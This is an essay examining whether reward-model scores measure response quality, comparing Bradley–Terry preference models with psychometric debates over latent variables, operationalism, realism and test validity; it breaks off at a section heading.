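# Do learned reward scores measure response quality? Latent variable realism and operationalism

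## What reward models do and what psychologists mean by a latent variable

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward score. To train it, developers have people or other AI systems read two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Training adjusts the network so that the responses these judges tend to pick score higher than the ones they tend to reject. Developers then use the score to train a language model, a network that generates text, to produce responses that score higher.

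People naturally read a high reward score as a sign of a good response. Psychologists have long disagreed over a similar reading of intelligence tests and personality questionnaires, which turn a person's answers into a score. They dispute whether that score measures something in the person or only summarises the answers. For reward models, the question is whether the reward score, r, measures response quality, q. Anyone who has the network can compute r. Response quality is how good a response is, taken as an attribute it has whether or not anyone has compared it with another.

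### How choices become a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model.

The data for the second step are triplets: a prompt, the response the judge chose and the response the judge rejected. Comparisons are popular because people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Some developers ask for rankings instead and break them into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six pairs.

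To build the network, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small final layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the text into one number. At the start that number means nothing. It acquires a use from the rule that links it to the choices, which in the standard case is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

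The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, judges should choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points raises this to about 88%.

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry rule in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Statisticians have since applied it to wine tasting, journal citations and animal behaviour. Social scientists use it to place texts on a scale, such as how negative an advertisement is (*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, 2025).

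Training consists of choosing the network's parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each triplet the developers compute a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjust the parameters to make the average loss small. If the chosen response leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. A tie costs 0.69, and if the rejected response leads by one point the loss is 1.31. In a chess table every player has a separate parameter, which nobody can estimate until the player has played. A reward model computes its score from the text, so it will also give a number to a response that no judge has ever seen.

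In the third step, the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the responses that scored well. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from a frozen copy of its earlier version. More simply, developers can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

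Some developers train "outcome" or "process" reward models on labels that mark an answer, or a step of reasoning, as correct or incorrect. Those labels raise different questions, so "reward model" here means a model fit to comparisons.

### Three responses and their scores

Suppose judges compare three responses, A, B and C, to a single prompt. They choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B over C in 73 of 100.

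The odds of A over B are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds, which is nearly 1 here, so A should score one point higher than B. B should score one point higher than C for the same reason. If C gets 0, then B gets 1 and A gets 2.

Minimising the loss gives the same result. Over the 100 comparisons of A with B, the average loss is 0.69 if the two have equal scores, 0.58 if A leads by one point and 0.67 if A leads by two. A larger lead reduces the loss on the 73 choices in favour of A but increases it on the 27 against. The average loss is lowest where the predicted share of choices for A equals the observed share.

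The scores give a prediction for A against C, a pair nobody has compared yet. The difference is 2 and σ(2) is 0.88, so judges should choose A about 88 times in 100. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer, since 2.7 times 2.7 is about 7.3, and odds of 7.3 to 1 are 88 in 100. This multiplication rule is, in a sense, the whole model, because the Bradley–Terry formula follows if odds must multiply along a chain in this way, as Hamilton and colleagues recount the statistician I. J. Good showing in 1955. If judges chose A over C only 60 times in 100, no three scores could reproduce all the counts.

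Only the differences between scores affect how well they fit the judges' choices. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 fit exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0, because adding a constant does not change the differences. C's score of 0 therefore does not mean that C is worthless, and A's score of 2 does not mean that A is twice as good as B. Judges only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the loss either. The choices therefore give no basis for comparing a score of 2 on one prompt with a score of 1 on another.

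### The intelligence test

The Bradley–Terry formula closely resembles one used in educational testing. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that a candidate passes a test with probability σ(ability − difficulty). Hamilton and colleagues explain that comparing A with B amounts to giving A a test whose difficulty equals B's strength. Reward scores therefore follow the same mathematics as a test in which each response is both a candidate and a question.

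In test theory, a latent variable is a quantity, such as ability, that a statistical model posits behind the observations and that is not itself observed. The observations related to it are called its indicators. In an intelligence test, the latent variable is intelligence and the indicators are the answers to the questions, or items. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the relation with an easy sum and two imaginary siblings. John's intelligence is two standard deviations below average, and he has a 0.70 chance of getting the sum right. Jane's is one standard deviation above average, and she has a 0.99 chance. For each item, the model has a curve that gives the chance of a right answer at every level of intelligence.

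Since nobody observes the level itself, the curve for a single item is impossible to check directly. The model has testable consequences only for several items together, and the main one is local independence. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, calls this one of the most common ways of defining a latent variable. The requirement is that, among people at the same level of the latent variable, the answers to different items are statistically independent. For two items and a latent variable η,

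P(both right | η) = P(first right | η) × P(second right | η).

An invented example illustrates the definition. Suppose half of a group are strong candidates, who get each of two items right with probability 0.9, and the other half are weak candidates, who do so with probability 0.3. In the whole group, 60% get each item right. If the items were unrelated, 36% would get both right, but 45% do (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.09), so a person who passes the first item is more likely than average to pass the second. Within each half, though, passing the first item doesn't change the probability of passing the second, so the latent variable, whether a candidate is strong or weak, accounts for the whole association. Bollen writes that if some association remains, the researcher has left out a latent variable and must add another. The definition also rules out indicators that influence one another,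 as when the answer to question 3 gives away the answer to question 4.

The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure. The judges' choices are the indicators, the strengths of the responses are the latent variables, and each choice is assumed to be independent of the others given the strengths. Breaking rankings into pairs strains this assumption, because a judge who ranks A over B and B over C has already put A over C, so the third choice involves no new judgment.

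These probabilities can be interpreted in two ways, a distinction Borsboom and colleagues take from the statistician Paul Holland. John's 0.70 may mean that he would get the sum right seven times in ten if his memory were wiped between attempts. Or it may mean that 70% of people at John's level always get the sum right and 30% never do. The same applies to the 73 choices for A. Perhaps each judge leans towards A but sometimes picks B, or perhaps 73 judges firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. If each judge chooses only once, both cases produce the same data.

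### Two directions for the arrow

In the models discussed so far, the latent variable causes its indicators. Psychologists call such models reflective. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of dominance, the tendency to want power over other people. Dominant people agree with more questionnaire statements such as "I would make a good military leader" than submissive people do, and in a reflective model the differences in dominance cause the differences in answers.

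Sociologists and economists often use a formative model, in which a variable summarises its indicators rather than causing them. Their usual example is socioeconomic status, which a researcher might compute from income, education and neighbourhood. When somebody gets a pay rise, their status goes up because income is one of its components.

*Position* (2025), a paper in favour of designing new tests for AI systems instead of giving them human ones, sets out both forms for use in evaluating AI. In the reflective form, the latent variable ξ generates each indicator, so that

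x₁ = λ₁ξ + error, x₂ = λ₂ξ + error,

and so on, where each λ expresses how strongly an indicator responds to ξ. In the formative form the latent variable is a weighted total of the indicators:

η = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + γ₃y₃.

The way a score is calculated does not determine whether the reflective or the formative model is right. A psychologist who scores the dominance questionnaire also adds up weighted answers, so the total is a function of the answers under either model. Borsboom and colleagues therefore distinguish the latent variable in the equations from the score that the researcher calculates. The models differ in their causal claims. On the reflective model, a change in dominance would change the answers, whereas the formative model does not require any underlying variable that affects the indicators.

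On a reflective model of reward scores, response quality causes the judges' choices. If response A is better than response B, judges notice this with some error, and the score estimates the difference from the pattern of their choices. On a formative model, the choices make up the quantity, so a high score means only that a response is the kind of text judges choose.

### Three views of the number

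Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three positions on what a latent variable is, including realism and constructivism. Realists think a latent variable stands for an attribute that exists independently of measurement. Constructivists think it is a construction of the human mind, which may be very useful but need not exist apart from measurement.

Operationalism is the view that a measured concept means only the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic statement of it in 1927: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes his favourite example, length. Measuring with a ruler and measuring with a beam of light are different operations, so strictly they define different concepts, even where their results agree.

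Calling a variable latent does not commit one to either view. *Latent variable theory* (2008) distinguishes latent from observed variables only by our access to them. A variable is latent when the inference to it from the data could be wrong. Bollen quotes the psychologist Jane Loevinger, for whom traits exist in people while constructs "exist in the minds and magazines of psychologists", but he leaves open whether latent variables are real or hypothetical.

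Writers on reward models use the language of more than one view. Lambert introduces the Bradley–Terry model by giving each item a "latent strength" that observed preferences noisily reflect, which is nearly word for word the reflective model. Earlier in the same chapter, he explains that a reward model gives the probability that a text is "of high quality", and adds in brackets that this means the chosen answer in a pair, a definition an operationalist could accept. Pukdee and colleagues observe that the usual statistical analyses assume true scores exist, though comparison data may come from a process without such scores.

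The history of the formula supports both sides. One derivation assumes that each item produces a sensation of varying strength in the judge, who picks the item with the stronger sensation. If the strengths follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. Another derivation, from 1963, makes no assumptions about what happens inside the judge. It requires only that, for a given schedule of comparisons, each item's total number of wins carries all the information about its strength. In the invented example, the totals are 73 for A, 100 for B (27 against A and 73 against C) and 27 for C. Anyone who knows these totals and the schedule can work out the scores without seeing the individual choices.

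The same scores of 2, 1 and 0 can therefore come from a theory of how judges perceive responses or from a tally of wins. Do the scores estimate a property of the three responses, or do they summarize the judges' choices?

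## The philosophical arguments for realism, operationalism and the positions between them

How we should read the three scores depends partly on what a fitted number can mean. Psychologists took one answer from Bridgman's operationalism and another from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced construct validity in 1955. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. In 2003, Borsboom and colleagues argued that anyone who fits a latent variable model has in effect given up operationalism for realism.

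### Operations and networks

Bridgman won the Nobel Prize in physics for work on matter at very high pressures, where the existing gauges failed and he had to devise new ones. He could not check the new gauges against the old ones at those pressures. A physicist in that position might understandably conclude that "pressure" means only what he does to get the number.

Psychologists had a similar difficulty with the mind. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, describes operationalism as the philosophical basis of behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to observable behaviour. Edwin Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. On this definition nobody has to show that a test measures intelligence, because the test defines what intelligence is. But a second test with different questions then defines a second intelligence.

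Before 1955 psychologists usually judged a test by how well it predicted some criterion, such as later marks. Cronbach and Meehl wanted a method for attributes that have no single obvious criterion. They held that a construct gets its definition from "a network of associations or propositions in which it occurs". Anxiety, for example, might be whatever rises before an examination, disturbs sleep and falls after a sedative. They list many kinds of evidence for such a construct, including the test's content, correlations among its items, and stability over time and under experimental intervention (their list is reprinted in Revelle, 2024, *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*). The same result can count for or against a test, depending on the theory. A score that hardly changes from month to month supports a test of intelligence but counts against a test of mood.

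The network gives a concept more meaning than any one test contains, so two tests can share a concept, but the concept need not refer to anything real. Borsboom complains that psychologists rarely have a network tight enough to give concepts meaning in this way. They have loose connections between loosely defined notions, which he calls "nomological sketchwork" (from *nomos*, Greek for law).

### The case for realism

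The 2003 argument starts from the difference between the latent variable η in the equations and the score that a psychologist calculates, usually a weighted sum of answers. If she calls the sum an estimate, she must mean that it estimates intelligence, not the symbol η, so she has to explain what intelligence is.

Suppose she replies, as an operationalist would, that the latent variable is the weighted sum. Borsboom and colleagues suggest replacing "latent variable" with "weighted sumscore" throughout any textbook on latent variables. The text becomes unintelligible. She would read, for instance, that a weighted sum of the answers underlies the answers. An operationalist can reply that textbook writers speak loosely.

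A harder problem arises from a test with three items, a, b and c. If the operations define the concept, a test of a and b measures one variable and a test of b and c measures another, so the full test can't measure a single variable. Psychologists routinely ask whether a test is unidimensional, that is, whether one latent variable accounts for all the answers, but a strict operationalist cannot formulate this question. She also has trouble with adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Two candidates may share few questions, and the examiner still places both on one scale.

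The operationalist can avoid this problem by defining "a, b and c are unidimensional" to mean that the answers show the pattern a one-variable model predicts. That would justify adaptive testing too, since the pattern allows an examiner to predict answers to questions that a candidate never saw. But the meaning now comes from a pattern across many tests rather than from the operations of any one of them. She has given up Bridgman's slogan and moved to instrumentalism, the view that a latent variable is a tool for prediction or for compressing data.

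Borsboom and colleagues object that instrumentalists can't explain why the tool works and have no principled reason for the weights in the sum. The weights come from latent variable theory. Someone who only wants a compact summary could use other weights, and principal components analysis would suit her better. The point about weights seems to me weaker than the point about unidimensionality, since an instrumentalist can defend the weights that best predict a stated outcome. But she then gives up the single score, because the best weights for predicting school marks will probably differ from the best weights for predicting performance at work. She also has no reason to call either sum the candidate's intelligence.

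Psychologists' choice of model also counts in favour of realism. The mathematics does not require them to use a reflective model for dominance and a formative one for socioeconomic status. They do so because they believe that people differ in dominance before they answer a questionnaire, and they do not believe this about status. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a reflective model fits realism, while a formative model fits constructivism, operationalism and instrumentalism.

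### Something to be wrong about

The argument most relevant to reward scores is about error. Suppose John's weighted score on an intelligence test is higher than Jane's, and the psychologist concludes that John is more intelligent. She could be mistaken, and the theory lets her calculate the probability of an error for two people at given levels of intelligence. But she can be wrong about who is more intelligent only if there is a fact about it that the scores fail to match. Borsboom and colleagues quote the psychologist Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." That is, anyone who admits that her judgments may be false has to think that they are about something.

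The same holds for estimation in general. Estimating a quantity means aiming at a value that one may miss, so they suggest that a consistent constructivist should speak of parameter determination instead. They expect the objection that this applies to only one school of statistics, since Bayesians treat a parameter as something one has degrees of belief about. They answer that Bayesian estimation is, if anything, harder to reconcile with constructivism. A Bayesian's degrees of belief over the possible values must add up to 1, so she claims to be certain that one of those values is the right one.

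Bayesians have a better reply than this suggests. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti considered someone who forecasts an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes and whose forecasts do not depend on the order of the outcomes. He proved that she forecasts exactly as if there were an unknown probability and she had degrees of belief about its value. She can therefore treat this probability, the parameter, as a device for organising her forecasts. When she says "I may be wrong about the parameter", she means that later outcomes may change her forecasts, and she makes no claim about anything behind the outcomes. This interpretation works well for predictions, but it leaves her no way to say that John is less intelligent than every future test will indicate.

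Psychologists often remark that no model is true. Borsboom and colleagues think this remark is compatible with realism, because saying that all models are misspecified implies that there is a correct specification, even if nobody has managed to write it down. To reject realism, a constructivist has to stop requiring that theories be true and ask only for empirical adequacy, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's term for a theory's agreement with everything observable.

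Borsboom and colleagues then show an odd consequence of taking "true" to mean only "fits the observations". They compare two models that predict exactly the same data, one with a single latent variable and the other with two that correlate. If "true" means only "fits the observations", assuming one model is the same as assuming the other, so a researcher who estimates the correlation between the two latent variables would be assuming that there is only one. Borsboom and colleagues concede that this need not trouble a constructivist, who never took the variables for things in the world. Their larger concession is that their arguments establish realism as the natural reading of what psychologists do with these models, but leave open whether it is the only one.

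### How far the realism goes

So the argument is about what users of latent variable models commit themselves to. Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, draws the same conclusion from psychologists' practice. He argues that their methods require them to regard abilities as real, whatever philosophy they profess, and that this is harmless and even productive. He also answers the common suspicion that latent variables are fictions because they aren't observed directly. In a town without rulers, a researcher could infer teenagers' heights from their weights and shoe sizes, and nobody would call height a fiction even though it would be a latent variable.

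However, a commitment to the existence of a latent variable is not evidence that it exists. An astrologer who calculates the influence of Saturn to two decimal places has to believe that Saturn has an influence, but her calculations don't show that it does. A good fit between model and data doesn't show that a latent variable exists either, because the pattern of answers the model predicts can arise without one.

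Realism might support fewer causal claims about intelligence than a psychologist who accepts it expects. Borsboom and colleagues defend the claim that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their answers, but they reject the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's answers. A cause has to vary with its effect, and the standard model treats each person's level as a constant. They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He tries a few rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. This account includes memory and insight, but not intelligence as a separate step. Intelligence explains why Einstein does better than John, but two people with the same level may reach their answers by different processes. Hood agrees about general intelligence, which he thinks makes sense only as a relation between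 individuals.

Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height. Einstein in platform shoes can reach the upper shelves, just as a taller man could. He differs from Einstein without the shoes in the same way that a taller man does, so "if he had been taller" has a clear meaning. To say the same of intelligence, psychologists would have to study individuals over time and find that one person varies along the dimension on which people differ from each other. Borsboom and colleagues doubt that psychologists will often find this. Where they don't, a realist must treat the latent variable as a property of the population that no single member has.

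### Useful fictions and provisional definitions

Revelle, a personality psychologist, would drop the commitment altogether. He calls factors, the latent variables in the most common kind of model, "convenient fictions", and regards them as one way among several of organising a table of correlations. Part of his case is empirical. If each question in a questionnaire reflects a shared attribute plus random error, then questions that barely correlate must consist mostly of error. The nine questions of one impulsivity scale correlate with one another at only 0.11 on average. But when people answer them again some weeks later, the answers to each question correlate with the earlier ones at 0.52. Random error would not produce that consistency, so each question must pick up something stable of its own, and a total over the questions includes some of it.

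This does not refute realism, since a realist can add a specific factor for each question, as Revelle's own equations do, but it undermines the habit of treating the total as a clean estimate of one attribute. Revelle's larger objection is to the aim of estimating such an attribute, because he wants psychologists to build tests that are useful for something. He recalls an argument against judging tests by prediction alone, which Jane Loevinger illustrated with an egg. Boiling one or two eggs is enough to find out how long an egg takes to boil, but it contributes nothing to chemistry. Revelle replies that boiling an egg is sometimes more important in practice than spending years on chemistry.

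*Representing and Constructing* (2018), a Cambridge doctoral thesis in philosophy, shares his scepticism but defends the tests. It argues that the usual checks on a questionnaire produce no evidence that its numbers represent quantities of anything, though the scores may still serve other purposes. It also argues that psychologists should judge a concept more by its usefulness than by whether it picks out a real attribute.

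Defenders of a more modest operationalism than Bridgman's also appeal to usefulness. They say that scientists may define some concepts by a test, and only for the time being. An early intelligence researcher might find that her puzzles and vocabulary questions produce stable scores without knowing whether one ability, several abilities or familiarity with tests explains them. If she says that for now "intelligence" means the result of her test, she avoids a guess she can't support. She has not denied that something causes the results, and later research may let her replace the definition with a bolder one. The concept of temperature developed in roughly this way, from sensations of hot and cold to thermometers and then to a theory that let physicists correct the thermometers.

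People who hold this position can answer the objection that every test creates a new concept. The Hamilton and Montgomery–Åsberg scales define depression differently, and the Hamilton scale gives more weight to bodily symptoms. But researchers have used regression to find the Montgomery–Åsberg score that corresponds to 7 on the Hamilton scale, the usual threshold for remission. They can compare results across the scales without assuming that both measure the same thing.

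Modest operationalism has no complete answer to the argument from error. A modest operationalist can ask whether repeated measurements agree with one another, which is a question about precision. To ask whether they are accurate, she must propose a definition that does not mention the test, and by her own account she then stops being an operationalist about that concept.

*Re-assessing the role of operational definitions in psychology* proposes a different compromise, in which psychologists define a construct as a latent variable in a joint model of how people produce their behaviour, self-reports and brain data. Such a definition does not depend on any single fixed procedure, and according to the paper it gives more reliable and valid measures than an operational definition does. This is in effect a precise version of Cronbach and Meehl's network. A constructivist could accept the proposal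 as it stands, but a realist would still want to know whether the model is true.

### Two accounts of validity

These disagreements also affect what people require of a valid test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it causally produce variation in the outcomes of the measurement. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. By this definition, a test of an attribute that does not exist is invalid, however well its scores predict other things.

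Most testing specialists follow a broader account that goes back to Messick. In his view, validity is a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, name five sources of evidence for such a judgment. An arithmetic test for ten-year-olds illustrates them:

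- **Content.** The questions should cover the arithmetic that the test claims to cover, and little else.
- **Response processes.** The pupils should be calculating, and not picking the option that looks most plausible.
- **Internal structure.** The answers should relate to one another as the interpretation predicts. If the score is supposed to reflect one ability, a single variable should account for them.
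- **Relations to other variables.** Scores should go with marks in mathematics more closely than with reading speed.
- **Consequences.** If the school uses the test to assign pupils to classes, somebody should look at the effects. Long-winded questions may send able pupils who are still learning English to the wrong class.

The person who proposes an interpretation has to make a case for it rather than add these up to a total, and the case may be stronger for one use than for another. Michael Kane, who developed this idea from 1992 onwards, asks the proposer to lay out the interpretation as a chain of inferences. One goes from what the pupil wrote to a score, another from the score to how the pupil would do on similar questions, and others to performance outside the test and to a decision. Each inference needs its own support.

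The accounts agree in easy cases. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts arithmetical ability quite well because both increase with age. For Borsboom and colleagues, shoe size is an invalid measure because arithmetical ability does not cause large feet. Judged by the *Standards*, shoe size has a good correlation in its favor but no supporting evidence from content or response processes.

They disagree about what the word "valid" describes. On the causal definition, it describes a relation between the attribute and the test, which may hold before anyone has evidence for it and may be absent despite excellent evidence. The consequences of using a test then affect whether anyone should use it, but not whether it is valid. On the argument-based account, validity belongs to an interpretation and comes in degrees, since the support for an interpretation can be stronger or weaker.

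On Kane's view, the causal definition seems to turn one demanding interpretation of test scores into a requirement for every test. A university that says an ability causes its applicants' answers has to defend that claim, but it is hard to see why a university that says only that the scores predict first-year engineering marks should have to. Borsboom and colleagues can reply that the second university has a useful predictor but has measured nothing. They can add that a good argument may support a false conclusion, as the arguments for phlogiston once did.

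Each account also faces a practical objection. *Is construct validation valid?* examines research on well-being, where psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's approach of balancing many kinds of evidence. It argues that this approach is defensible in principle, but that in practice researchers rely on a narrow set of statistical tests and avoid theory, so they don't secure valid measures. The causal definition is simpler but harder to apply. Borsboom and colleagues had acknowledged in 2003 that researchers cannot identify most latent variables apart from their indicators. A researcher who knows about an attribute only through test scores can hardly show that it causes them. She needs an independent way to change or detect the attribute, and for many psychological attributes nobody has one.

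### Proxy rewards, reward errors and misspecified rewards

People who work with reward models talk like realists. They call the reward score a proxy, talk about errors in the reward, and call a reward misspecified when it favours responses that nobody wanted. A proxy stands in for something else, and by the argument from error, an error or a misspecification requires something that the score fails to match.

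An operationalist can treat an intelligence test score as a summary of the answers the candidate gave. She can't treat a reward model's score for a new response as a summary of judges' choices about it, because no judge has compared that response with anything. She might say that the score means whatever number the network returns, in which case it is never wrong. Or she might say that it forecasts the choices that judges of a certain kind would make. A forecast can be wrong, so on this second reading she can keep most of the vocabulary of accuracy and error.

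An operationalist could give "reward error" a meaning. In the invented example, judges chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, which put A one point ahead. If the same kind of judges went on comparing and the share settled at 70%, the lead would settle at 0.85, and the operationalist could call the difference of 0.15 an error. Classical test theory, the older theory of mental tests, has the same kind of concept. A person's "true score" is the average she would get over endless repetitions of one test, with her memory wiped in between. Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, calls the true score an operationalist concept because the repetitions define it. It therefore represents an attribute only if the attribute is also defined by the test.

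An operationalist can also call the Bradley–Terry formula misspecified, meaning that it forecasts comparisons incorrectly. She could say this if the odds that judges prefer A to C didn't equal the odds that they prefer A to B times the odds that they prefer B to C. A realist would suspect, for instance, that the judges respond to more than one attribute. Both would look for a better model.

To explain "proxy", the operationalist needs two procedures. Suppose the 100 judges spent a minute on each pair, and a second panel spends an hour on each pair and checks every factual claim. The second panel chooses A over B only 40 times in 100, which puts A about 0.4 points behind, whereas the quick score put A ahead. If the developers care about the careful score but use the quick one because it takes less time, then the quick score is a proxy for the careful one. This explanation doesn't mention response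 quality.

Some of the arguments of 2003 also lose force in this setting. Lambert's "latent strength", which preferences noisily reflect, does badly in the substitution test, because preferences would then reflect a function of preferences. But the formula can also be derived by multiplying odds, without assuming a strength, so the objection applies only to one way of introducing it. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C take the place of the items a, b and c. A strict operationalist has no reason to expect these comparisons to predict anything about A and C, but a more modest one can treat the figure of 88 in 100 as a hypothesis and collect the data.

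Developers who call reward scores proxies are therefore committed to some target, such as the choices of a careful panel or the satisfaction of users a month later, but not to realism about response quality. Whether a reward score measures any attribute, and which one, is a separate question.

Realists have to say what sort of causal claim they are making. The claim that fits the standard model is that differences in quality between responses cause differences in how often judges choose them. A judge may notice a wrong date, like the layout and remember a similar answer that misled her. Quality need not be a step in her reasoning, just as intelligence was not a step in Einstein's. A researcher can correct the wrong date and leave the rest of the text alone, but it is much less clear how to make a person more intelligent without changing anything else.

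The operationalist can't fully restate the realist's claim of error when every available panel makes the same mistake. Suppose response A is a computer program with a flaw that no judge can find. When the program fails a year later, the operationalist can count the failure as a new observation and say that the score was a poor predictor of it. A realist can add that the program already had the flaw when the judges chose it, so the high score was a mistake from the start. Before the failure, the operationalist can say only that some later observation may conflict with the score. If the flaw never shows up in any observation, she can't describe an error at all, and she may well feel that she has lost nothing.

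An operationalist could try to allow for error in judges' choices by defining quality through the choices they would make with unlimited time and full information. Nobody can carry out that procedure, so this is no longer an operational definition in Bridgman's sense. It also leaves open why more information should lead to better choices. A realist can answer that it lets judges see more of what was already good or bad in the response. A constructivist can answer that choosing with full information is simply what people mean by judging well. On the constructivist account, quality still depends on how judges would choose, though not on any actual judges, and a response would have it even if nobody ever compared it with another.

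## What a reward score could be measuring

Developers who fit a reward model are measuring responses, and the judges who compare those responses are part of the measuring instrument, as questions are when psychologists test people's intelligence. A judge's knowledge, preferences and time spent on each pair affect the result, much as the wording of a question affects a test score. Developers have to hope that the responses would keep their order if they replaced half the judges, just as psychologists hope that candidates would keep their order if they replaced half the questions.

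### Three quantities

The word "score" can refer to three quantities that may differ: the quality of a response, q; its strength, s; and its reward score, r. Strength is the number that the Bradley–Terry model assumes underlies judges' choices. If the model were right, the strengths would exactly reproduce the choice rates of a given kind of judge over unlimited comparisons. Li, Fu and Guo (2026) use separate notation for s and r in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*. They assume that choices follow an "underlying ground-truth reward function" and train a network to approximate it. That function describes choices, and their equations contain no term for quality.

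In the invented example, A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a trained network gives them scores of 1.7, 1.2 and 0. It predicts that judges will choose A over B about 62 times in 100, when they do so 73 times. Suppose also that A recommends a wrong dose of a medicine and the judges haven't noticed, so B is the better answer. More data and a larger network could bring r closer to s, but they wouldn't correct the preference for A, because more judges of the same kind would miss the error too.

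If quality affects the reward score, it does so in several steps. A judge reads two responses, and quality affects her choice only where she notices a difference and cares about it. Length, layout and a confident tone can also sway her. Developers then adjust the network to fit all the choices at once. A pair often gets only one judgment, so the network can't learn a preference probability of 73% from that pair alone and has to infer it from choices between similar texts. If judges liked long answers to cooking questions, long answers about tax law may get higher scores too.

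After training, the judges play no further part, and the network's final layer reduces its internal representation of the text to the score. Li and colleagues report that a reward model can give similar scores to responses with opposite content, or even rank them in the wrong order, although its representations clearly separate them. The final layer therefore loses some of what the network has extracted from the text. Other relevant facts never reach the network. For example, "The museum is open today" may be correct on Sunday and wrong on Monday, but r is the same on both days unless the prompt contains the date.

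### What the strengths could stand for

Since r at best approximates s, the dispute is mostly about s. The obvious candidate for s is quality. On this reading, judges choose A because it is the better response and they can tell, with some error.

Another candidate is a preference that the judges share. Suppose that before they saw A, most of them liked answers that open with a sentence of reassurance, and that this preference led them to choose A. The strength then measures how much a response appeals to people with that taste.

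The strengths might also stand for a weighted bundle of attributes, say half accuracy, a third clarity and the rest tone. Somebody has to choose those attributes. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, a paper on psychiatric diagnosis, calls it "measurement by fiat" when an authority decides which criteria make up the thing measured. Finally, the strengths might only summarize a table of vote counts in a few numbers, and stand for nothing beyond the votes.

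Replacing the judges with a panel that finds reassurance irritating would show how these differ. A's quality and its total on a fixed checklist would stay the same. Its appeal would change, because appeal is a relation between a response and a group of people, and the tally of votes would change too.

Evidence that choices have a common cause does not show that the cause is quality. A manufacturer may find that customers reliably choose the saltier of two soups. Their taste for salt is real and explains the sales, but the manufacturer learns nothing about nutrition from the finding. In the same way, the judges' shared taste could be a real cause of their choices, and the reflective model could be true of it, even if the strengths were weak evidence of quality. So evidence that reward scores track preferences does not show that they are only a tally. A score can also be about quality, as a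 company's checklist total is about quality as the company conceives it, without anyone having to suppose that the score causes anything.

Writers on reward models often move from quality to preference without comment. Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a response's score as "indicating its quality" and later as "a proxy for human judgment". Lambert calls the score a "quality score" in a table comparing types of reward model, but introduces the method as training "a reward model of human preferences". Work on generative reward models, which write out an assessment of two responses before choosing one, makes the same shift. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as evaluating the "comparative quality" of the two responses, then counts an answer as correct if it matches a "preference label".

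The shift from preference to quality affects what counts as a fault in the scores. Li and colleagues describe reward models as "learned proxies for human preferences", but they also treat it as a sign of noise when responses of similar quality get noticeably different scores. Such differences are noise if the score is meant to measure quality, but they may be accurate if it is meant to measure preference, since judges can like one of two equally good responses much better. Their remedy brings the scores of responses with similar internal representations closer together. It raised the trained language models' win rate by up to 6.3 points on a benchmark called Arena-Hard. Another language model picks the winners there, so the improvement could reflect better measurement of either quality or preference.

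### A score computed from text

On one argument, reward scores are formative. A reward model takes in a text and returns a number, so features of the text seem to make up the score, as income and education make up socioeconomic status. If the argument is right, there is no point in asking what the score reflects.

A reward score r can measure quality even though a network computes it. A digital thermometer also computes its reading, from the electrical resistance of a sensor, but temperature does not consist of resistance. The reading measures temperature because it varies with temperature and hardly varies otherwise. If the formula were badly written, the reading would vary with humidity too. Whether r measures quality likewise depends on what makes r vary. The indicators in the measurement model behind a reward score are the judges' choices, not the network's inputs, and the network is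 a device for estimating strengths from those choices.

The thermometer comparison is imperfect because temperature acts on the sensor, whereas quality doesn't act on the text. A response is good because of what it contains, given the prompt and the facts. A bathroom scale is a closer comparison. A person's weight is the sum of the weights of her body's parts, yet the total moves the needle. Similarly, the text could determine how good a response is, and the judges could respond to how good it is.

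### Quality as a bundle

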